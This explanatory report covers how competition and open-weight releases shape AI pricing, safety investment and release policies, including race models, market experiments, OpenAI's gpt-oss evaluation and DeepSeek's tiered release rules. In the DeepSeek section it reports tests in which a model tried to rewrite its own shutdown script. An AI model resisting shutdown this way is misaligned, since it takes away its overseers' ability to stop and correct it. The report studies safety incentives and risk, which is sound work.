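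A few large customers can also move a marketplace's figures quickly. DeepSeek went from under 1% of Vercel's tokens in April 2026 to second place in July. Vercel found that Google's share of personal-assistant tokens fell by more than half in one month, and that most of the lost share went to DeepSeek. Such a sudden change looks more like a few popular apps switching their default model than thousands of companies making the same choice.

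The marketplaces are therefore good evidence that customers who can switch easily will move much of their work to cheap open models, but they are a poor guide to open models' share of the whole market.

### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices cover companies that OpenRouter barely sees. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* compares the falls around two Chinese launches, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026:

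| Change in price | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index of large US companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet, Google's owner | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

DeepSeek's R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's o1-preview, an earlier version of R1's closest rival, cost $15 and $60. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, and investors worried that AI would need far fewer chips than they had expected. That worry has not come true. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

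K3 offered no comparable saving. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 was slower. Investors seem to have treated K3 as another strong competitor at roughly the market price. Z.ai and MiniMax suffered most because they depend heavily on selling models, while Alibaba has cloud and shopping businesses that can profit from cheap models.

This explanation makes sense, but two or three days of share prices can't prove it. Companies were reporting their earnings during both periods. In July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies in general, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The figures are raw price changes, not adjusted for these effects. K3's weights were not yet public, so investors were reacting to a new paid service and a promise of open weights. A strong closed model from Moonshot might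 have hurt Z.ai just as much.

### Did open releases make closed models cheaper?

Open releases create price competition among hosts. The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because new hosts joined to sell open models. According to Demirer and colleagues, open models' prices changed in 10.5% of weeks, weighted by use, compared with 0.9% for closed models.

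R1 should have been a good test of whether this competition spreads to closed models. If closed developers had cut prices in response, the models that cost most compared with DeepSeek's would probably have changed most. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* looked for this pattern in the eight weeks after the release. A model that had cost 2.7 times as much as another moved by only about 3% relative to it. Anthropic never changed the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the biggest earner on OpenRouter. It launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month after R1 and later Claude 4 Sonnet, at nearly identical prices. (These are list prices, so any private discounts for large customers would not appear.)

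The same study estimates that the price of a given level of AI capability and speed still fell by about 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026. But nearly all of that drop came from new models that offered more for the money. Customers who stayed with the same models paid about 11% more each year, weighted by use, mainly because two popular models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, became more expensive after cheap introductory offers.

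If open releases made closed models cheaper, they probably did so by lowering the launch prices of new models. Google and xAI released cheap models, possibly in part because of competition from DeepSeek. But they were also competing with other closed developers, and chips and software were becoming more efficient. List prices fell most sharply between mid-2023 and early 2024, before DeepSeek released V3 or R1, though Meta's Llama was already available. Nagle and Yue think open models probably hold down the prices of closed models, but they can't rule out other explanations.

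A better test would compare closed models that faced a new open rival with similar ones that didn't, while computing costs changed equally for both. That is almost impossible because new models come out so often. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* followed the leading models of four developers and counted between 48 and 74 comparable or better rival releases during each model's life, or more than one every two weeks. The available evidence therefore shows that open releases coincided with cheaper AI, but not that they caused closed developers to charge less.

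Losing customers to newer models has been a bigger problem for developers than falling prices. A leading model typically loses half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Over the first year, newer models from other companies, both open and closed, take about four fifths of the lost share, and price cuts on older models account for almost none of it. A developer therefore has more reason to release its next model quickly than to discount the current one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of K3's launch, and Opus 5 overtook K3 on a widely used ranking, but Anthropic must have started work on Opus 5 long before K3 launched.

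## How competition changes what a developer spends on safety

Testing takes weeks, and developers lose customers to newer models quickly enough for that delay to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for extra tests may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But customers dislike models that leak their data or insult their clients, so careful developers may win business. Researchers have mostly studied these two pressures separately. In race models, safety work slows developers down and the fastest one wins a prize, while in market models, developers spend money on safety and recover some of it through higher fees.

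### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, and several later papers build on its model. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

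Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms. For a firm, e is roughly the size of the prize, because coming second is worse when the winner takes more.

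Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of its nearest rival, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the rival can win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the rival cuts its precautions. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the rival would have to go below 0.2 to win. That is worth no more than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so the rival stops competing. The leader can therefore be only as safe as:

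**leader's safety = lead ÷ e** (up to a maximum of 1)

The leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2 if its lead shrinks to 0.1 or if e doubles to 1. The leader wins either way, but it has to take risks to stop its rival from overtaking it.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of that reduction divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the teams' safety level and e is how much a team prefers winning safely to a rival winning safely. But lowering safety also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = μ / (e × n), so safety falls as the number of teams rises.

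The chance of a disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 1, also depends on what the teams know:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, also knows when cutting precautions would help most. Adding teams raises the risk in every case in this table, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it can lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then make it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins.

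The race model has no customers, and a team in it gains nothing from safety except a better chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. These assumptions may be reasonable for a race to a single transformative invention, but they poorly describe companies that release an AI model every few months and need people to keep paying for it.

### A prize for speed and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers over the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses how much to put into making its models more capable. Going faster is dangerous because safety knowledge takes time to build up. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three businesses.

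Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, which makes up half of the industry's value at the end. A developer that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time instead of 33%. The developer also ignores part of the danger it creates, because it counts the possible loss of its own business but not the possible loss of its rivals' businesses.

A month's delay is worthwhile for a racing developer only if it reduces the hazard (the accumulated risk of catastrophe) by at least:

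**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a later payoff is worth), κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the pace for everyone, nobody could gain on anyone else and the industry would count the whole danger, so the threshold would be only r, or 0.25%. The difference in outcomes is enormous:

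| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One pace for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario, and some of them are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that racing developers would choose to spend 50% on research. How much of the added risk comes from the prize is also uncertain. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common pace, but removing it after the developers count the full danger closes only 39%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these shares fall to 69% and 20%.

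Safety effort is fixed in this model, so it can't show developers cutting their safety budgets. But Gan tested the effect of requiring every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%. The developers respond by racing faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 54%, but by less than it would have at the old speed. A developer's safety budget can therefore be a misleading measure of how careful it is.

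The number of competitors matters too. Two developers would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance.

Gan also proves that openness could remove the problem. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier, and nobody could get ahead and win the prize by hurrying. Extra research by one developer would add as much danger as before, but it would bring that developer's arrival forward by only a third as much, because the shared frontier moves with the average of all three developers' research. Each developer would then weigh time against danger in the same proportion as the whole industry, and would slow to the common pace.

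Real releases fall well short of this. They are delayed, developers keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what is published. An open-weight release also shares only a finished model, which reveals less than the research behind it. The theoretical model also leaves out the cost of contributing research. A real company that had to share every finding immediately might slow down because it could no longer raise the money.

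### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Safety can bring in revenue. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses one developer that sells access to a model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty.

The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over its fee. Each agency can add safety training of its own before the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is:

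**a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β**

Here n is the number of training examples the developer collects, and k is the number the agency adds. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the developer's general examples suit the agency's work less well than the agency's own examples do. The parameter b sets the cost of avoidable accidents, β measures how quickly training reduces that cost, and a covers the remaining costs.

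An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, so each agency does more safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit. With five agencies, fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the excess is about 53% by his formulas.

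This isn't necessarily too much safety for everyone else. Counting both profits and consumers' gains from lower prices, the same five agencies do about 3% too little safety work. If their services are more alike, at 0.8 on the scale, they do about 9% too much. Neither comparison includes the harm accidents do to consumers.

More competition can still reduce safety training at each agency. Going from two agencies to five, with everything else the same, cuts it by about 17%, because each agency sells less and has less to lose from accidents. Even so, competing agencies spend more on safety training than they would if they decided together.

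The developer, by contrast, trains too little, because each round of training helps every agency but the developer bargains with each separately and keeps only part of what they gain. If it keeps half, charges a flat subscription and has ρ = 0.5, it does a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. Charging by the token lowers this to about 18% in the five-agency example, because a per-token fee makes an agency less competitive and so limits how much it will pay.

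Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more safety training by the developer, but no single agency will pay for training that also helps its competitors. In this case the agencies do the missing training themselves, which costs more. The finished chatbots are just as safe, because each agency trains to the same level whatever the developer does. The developer's underspending makes the chatbots less safe only where it would otherwise have done so much training that the agencies added none of their own.

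Tsoy also considers what happens if the agencies can use an open-weight model instead. The closed developer has to lower its fees, but its safety spending doesn't change, because each extra training example still saves the agencies as much as before and the developer still gets the same share of the saving. However, an agency that switches to the open model may end up with a less safe chatbot, because Tsoy assumes here that nobody upstream adds further safety training.

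This is a reason not to assume that a developer with lower profits will cut safety spending. But the argument depends on the developer making enough profit to stay in business, and a company short of cash may cut spending that would have paid off later. Tsoy also assumes that the agencies bear the cost of accidents and that no agency can use AI to drive the others out. His results cover errors such as toxic language and bad advice, and he explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

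### How much of the benefit the developer keeps

The underspending by Tsoy's developer follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that spending s on safety produces a total benefit of B√s for everyone who uses a model. The square root means that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Each unit of safety work costs c, and the developer keeps a share φ of the benefit, through higher fees or fewer losses. Its profit from safety work is:

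**φ × B × √s − c × s**

This is highest when s = (φB / 2c)². If B is 20, c is 1 and all amounts are in millions of dollars, a developer that keeps 80% of the benefit spends $64 million, and one that keeps 40% spends $16 million. Halving φ cuts spending by three quarters and the total benefit by half, from $160 million to $80 million. The effect is weaker if the returns to safety work diminish faster. With a fourth root instead of a square root, halving φ would cut spending by about 60%.

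Applying the same arithmetic to open releases is inference, because none of the papers measures φ. An open release probably lowers φ when rival hosts sell the model. For example, if the developer makes the model better at refusing to leak customer data, every host can offer the improvement without paying for it. A licence that gives the developer part of the hosts' revenue, as Moonshot has been seeking for Kimi K3, would offset some of the drop in φ.

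A release also raises B, because more people use the model. Suppose use triples and B rises to 60, while φ drops from 80% to 20%. The developer's spending falls from $64 million to $36 million. The total benefit to users still rises from $160 million to $360 million, because each improvement reaches three times as many of them. But the best level of spending for the developer and users together rises from $100 million to $900 million, so the shortfall is far larger.

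Openness could also raise φ. A bank considering a closed model has to trust the developer's description of its safeguards or test them from outside. With the weights, the bank can run its own tests on its own data, check that the model hasn't changed since, and examine its internals. If buyers can recognise a safer model, they may pay more for it. But the developer earns this money only if buyers also purchase something from it, such as hosting or support. Competitors can also study the same weights and copy what works.

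An open-weight developer also has a commercial reason to favour filters and monitoring on its own service over safeguards built into the model, because every other host gets the built-in safeguards for free. Filters and monitoring on the developer's service do not protect people who use the model elsewhere.

Many of the worst harms fall on people who buy nothing from anyone in the chain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of victims of sexual images made without their consent. Neither an open nor a closed developer can charge these people for protection, so φ is close to zero for such harms unless courts, regulators or public anger make the developer pay.

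*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that competition can make a developer too willing to release a model, if the release wins users or undercuts a competitor while the harm from misuse falls on other people. But a developer can also be too reluctant to release a model, because keeping it closed protects the developer's subscriptions and keeps users dependent on it. This is so even if the restriction doesn't improve security and keeps the model from people who would use it for defence.

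### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests whether people behave as the race models predict. It adapts a game from *To regulate or not* (2019) in which companies can develop AI safely or skip precautions and go faster. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the task.

Participants played in pairs, with each player acting as a company. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two Safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2,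 and tied players split the prize.

Only winners and tied players faced a penalty for choosing Unsafe. They could lose everything they had earned in the race, with a probability equal to the share of their choices that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. The table gives expected earnings in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules, beside what people actually did from the second round on:

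| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against an always-Safe rival | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the game isn't really a race to the bottom. It can become one when the maximum risk is 60% or 90%. A single Unsafe choice can then beat a careful rival while adding little risk, but if both players keep trying to outdo each other, they end up much worse off.

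The results supported neither of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han made before collecting data: that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often. But about 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in choices was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality and other factors.

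The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. Among players in an average position who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

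The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was barely significant, and it disappeared or reversed when the player had just chosen Unsafe. In a simpler analysis that didn't separate these cases, players who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions failed, so another experiment should test them.

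Every participant had a rival and a prize, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased risk-taking. Measuring that would require a comparison group that made the same choices without a rival, or with a smaller prize.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and collected 60 records of play for each. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. These averages can hide very different behaviour at different levels of risk. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

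The models didn't respond consistently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this comparison confuses cause and effect, because a player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be leading. In the human data, the same problem could hide an effect of falling behind.

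Adding competitors didn't reliably make the models choose Unsafe more often. GPT-5-nano chose it 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. Changing the prompt's description of the executive from the most cautious to the most daring had a much larger effect, raising Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

A language model may also give a valid answer without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly calculated how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. These results are useful for anyone planning to let AI agents make competitive decisions, but they are weak evidence of how companies behave.

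The human experiment isn't much closer to a real company. Its players were anonymous, risked a few pounds and finished in about 20 minutes. A developer should be more careful than the players because its safety staff can object, its customers can leave and regulators can investigate it. But the players put only themselves at risk, while a developer's mistakes can hurt strangers, and that should make it less careful. The experiment makes it plausible that developers imitate a careless rival, but finding out whether they do requires evidence about developers.

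### Openness shrinks both the lead and the prize

Apart from Gan's ideal case, none of the race models includes an AI system that anyone can download, so applying them to open-weight releases is an inference. In the formula from Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, and an open release can reduce both the lead and e.

Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2 and e is 0.5, so its safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. It then releases its weights, and competitors learn enough from them to halve the lead to 0.1. If the release also halves the value of winning, because everyone now has the model, e falls to 0.25 and safety stays at 0.4. If e falls only to 0.4, safety drops to 0.25. The release makes the leader less safe only if it shrinks the lead by a larger proportion than it shrinks e.

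A release by the developer in second place doesn't change the leader's advantage over that developer, so it doesn't immediately make the race closer at the front. But the leader can no longer charge as much, which lowers e and, in this model, makes it safer. The danger comes later, when developers further back have caught up with second place by building on the released model, and one of them is more likely to challenge the leader. Most open-weight releases have come from developers behind the front, so this case is probably more common.

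How far e falls depends on what the developers are racing for. If they are competing for this year's revenue from selling tokens, a good free model removes much of the prize. If they expect the first company with a much more powerful AI to gain a lasting advantage, releasing last year's model for free hardly reduces the prize. Openness would then help the followers catch up while leaving the prize almost as large, which is the worst combination for safety.

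Fast copying also has a limited effect on the urge to hurry. If open releases let competitors match any new model within four months, no developer can hold a longer lead, so the most it can gain by racing is smaller. In Gan's formula, a four-month head start over two equal rivals gives a 40% chance of the prize, compared with 55% for a full year. But the first month of a lead is worth as much as before, so developers still have reason to release slightly earlier than each other.

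A free model could reduce safety spending by taking customers from closed developers. Halving a model's users roughly halves the benefit of safety work on it, which in the capture-share example would cut spending to a quarter of its previous level. On OpenRouter, however, use of the leading closed models kept growing even as their share fell. A developer whose sales are still growing has more users to protect, even if it earns less from each one.

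Competition probably also changes which kinds of safety developers pay for. Customers notice when a support assistant invents a refund policy or reveals another shopper's address, and they can switch to a competitor. They are much less likely to notice whether a model would help a stranger make a weapon. A developer under pressure from free models could therefore spend more on reliability and privacy and less on testing for dangerous capabilities, without reducing its total safety budget.

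## How one developer's release affects another's release rules

If a developer's release rules compare each new model with those already available, the rules can become looser even if the developer doesn't cut its safety budget. A release by any company changes the comparison for the others. OpenAI made such a comparison before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and DeepSeek included one in the policy it published on December 3, 2026.

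### What marginal risk measures

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to the risk from models already available. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into company networks with the help of AI, and 20 of them succeed using the best free model. If a developer publishes the weights of a slightly better model, 21 will succeed. Blocking that release would prevent only one break-in a year, because the other 20 attackers can use the existing model. Someone who looks at the new model alone will count all 21 break-ins and may want to block the release.

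Comparing a model with what people would really use instead is the right way to work out what a single release decision changes. A closed model with the same abilities is only a partial substitute, since its host can filter requests and ban accounts, so an open release that merely equals it can add a lot of risk. A model small enough to run on a laptop can also add risk even if it scores no higher than Kimi K3, because it is available to people who could never run Kimi K3.

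Risk can build up when many developers apply the test one after another. Suppose each developer's rule allows a release to raise the number of successful break-ins by at most 5% over the current figure. The first release takes the number from 20 to 21, and the second takes it to about 22. After ten releases it is about 33, and after fifteen it is about 42, more than double the original figure, even though every developer has followed the rule. If they had all measured against the original 20, the total could never have passed 21. Nobody can recall published weights, so the starting point for the next comparison never moves back down.

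Two developers can also use each other's expected releases to justify their own. Suppose each has a finished model whose release would raise break-ins from 20 to 30. If each expects the other to publish, each can argue that its own release adds nothing. Both then publish, and neither counts the ten extra break-ins against its own release. The argument is sound only if the other company would have published anyway, which is hard to know in advance.

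### How OpenAI judged gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions to see how dangerous it could become if misused. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and released it.

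OpenAI asked two questions about the altered model. The first was whether it reached the level of danger that OpenAI's own framework calls High, in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks, and OpenAI found that it did not. The second was whether a release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI found that open models from Chinese developers came close to the altered model on most of the tests. Only the second question depends on what other companies have published. A model that reached High would have been very hard to justify releasing, however strong its competitors were.

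Özcan and colleagues object that the comparison had a shifting baseline, was tied to the company's internal framework and was made without outside oversight. OpenAI did ask outside experts to review its method, but that review did not give them the power to stop a release. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, though they may have tested the models privately. Either way, their models became part of the comparison for the next developer to release one, and counted equally with a model that OpenAI had spent weeks trying to misuse.

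### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed commitments to test their models for severe threats and be open about the models' abilities and limits, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). DeepSeek was more specific in its twelve-page policy summary of December 2026, where it stated when it would not publish a model's weights.

The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people on a large scale, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, gives self-replication, deception and power-seeking as examples of the behaviour DeepSeek has in mind.

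In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Inclination matters because a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is a different case from one that shows that tendency (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

A model's safeguards depend on how people get it. DeepSeek therefore approves its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately, and a model safe enough for the website may still fail approval as a download. DeepSeek also tests each open-weight candidate with the service safeguards switched off, since other people will run it that way. In tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without service safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according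 to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones:

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply strict safeguards, consider releasing in stages and get approval from the company's ethics committee |
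| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Get the committee's approval and show, in a documented red-line analysis, that the remaining risk is safely below the red line |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek grades each risk area separately, so a model with average scores overall could be rated L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks.

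A red line is a level of risk the developer has decided not to accept. DeepSeek's analysis draws on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with five types of red line across the four areas. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the analysis considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

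These rules leave a lot to DeepSeek's judgement. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that the company relies on experts instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full safety-margin analysis. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, security, legal and product, and it may invite outside experts. The people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. Each model card (the public description released with a model) must list the risks DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for publishing the model. Outsiders will therefore know that DeepSeek considered the safety margin sufficient, but may be unable to check its size.

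It is also unclear whether the policy is in force. On December 4, the day after the policy's publication, 观察者网 found that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website, and gave no reason.

### A model at 64, before and after a release at 65

Suppose developers score models from 0 to 100 on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the strongest closed one scores 80. DeepSeek has a new model that scores 65, which makes it L2. The company carries out the red-line analysis, adds safeguards, gets its committee's approval and publishes the weights.

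A rival that has adopted the same rules is about to release a model that scores 64. The table shows how DeepSeek's release changes what the rival has to do:

| | Before DeepSeek's release | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest open-weight model | 60 | 65 |
| Tier of the rival's model | L2 | L1 |
| Tests without service safeguards | Required | Required |
| Red-line analysis | Required | Not required |
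| Committee approval | Required | Not required |

The rival's model is as capable as it was the day before. DeepSeek would get no such relief if the rival released first, because DeepSeek's model, at 65, would still be stronger than the rival's, at 64, and would stay L2.

The rule therefore lets a company skip most of the work if another company has already released a stronger open-weight model. This gives a developer with a model at 64 less reason to rush, because it can avoid the extra review by waiting. But the first company's work doesn't make the second company's model any safer. DeepSeek may have found and fixed a dangerous weakness in its own model during the review, while the rival releases a model with the same weakness.

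Progress by closed developers moves the upper boundary in the same way. If the best closed model improves from 80 to 90, an open-weight candidate at 82 drops from L3 to L2. The change is smaller because the candidate still needs a red-line analysis, but the drop has little to do with marginal risk. An attacker banned by the closed developer can't use its model but could download and use the open-weight one.

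### Where the red line has to apply

A fixed red line could stop this drift. Suppose DeepSeek's red line for cyberattacks is the level of danger posed by a model that scores 70 and has no special protections.

If every developer followed these rules, judged its models correctly and used no special protections, the red line would hold even though L1 models skip the analysis. Nobody would publish an L2 or L3 model that scores above 70, so the strongest open-weight model would never score above 70, and every L1 model is by definition weaker than that model.

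But a single company can break this arrangement. Suppose a careful developer has a model that scores 74, which is L2 and would fail the red-line analysis. If a competitor without any such policy then publishes a model that scores 75, the developer's model becomes L1 and no longer needs the analysis. The least careful company has in effect moved the limit for everyone. If the red line also applied to L1, the model at 74 would still fail.

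The limit can also drift when every company follows the rules, because the tiers are based on capability, while the red line is based on the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose the strongest open-weight model still scores 60, and a developer has a model at 72 with safeguards that are unusually hard to remove. The developer finds that the model is about as dangerous as an ordinary one at 66, so it passes. A competitor's model scores 71 and has no special protections. That model would have failed as L2, but the release at 72 has made it L1. Releasing it adds risk, because attackers who couldn't remove the first model's safeguards can use the second model.

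DeepSeek's policy offers some protection against this. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek records both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to each risk, and that it won't release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. If DeepSeek applied the second rule strictly to L1 models, it would work much like a red line at every tier. However, 程 describes the red-line analysis only for L2 and L3, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that L1 models need only pass the applicable safety assessment. How well the policy resists the ratchet therefore depends on how demanding that assessment is.

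### What other developers' frameworks allow

DeepSeek's tiers change automatically when a stronger open-weight model comes out. The big American developers have instead written clauses that let them take competitors' behaviour into account. They revise these documents often, so later versions may differ from the ones in the table:

| Framework | What triggers the clause | What the company must disclose | What floor remains |
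|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI confirms that another developer has a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | That it is changing its requirements, with information showing that its safeguards are still stronger | Stronger safeguards than the other developer's, and no meaningful increase in overall risk |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | The overall level of risk from AI, including Anthropic's own models | None stated |
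| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Nothing specific | None stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | The same catastrophe is already possible without Meta's model | Nothing specific | No release of a model that gives attackers significant extra help |

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully written, and OpenAI said its floor was meant to avoid a race to the bottom. The floor should keep two companies that both follow it from repeatedly undercutting each other. Suppose their safeguards rate 8 and 7 out of 10. The company at 8 could go down to just above 7 at most, and the company at 7 couldn't cut anything, because it is already below the other.

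A company that ignores the rule can still lower the floor for the others. If a third developer's safeguards rate 1, a floor defined only by comparison would let the other two reduce theirs to just above 1. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent that, but it is also a marginal-risk test. The more harm the third developer's model already makes possible, the less harm OpenAI appears to add by reducing its own safeguards.

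A competitor's open-weight model is especially likely to trigger such a clause, because almost all highly capable open models lack safeguards comparable to those of closed models.

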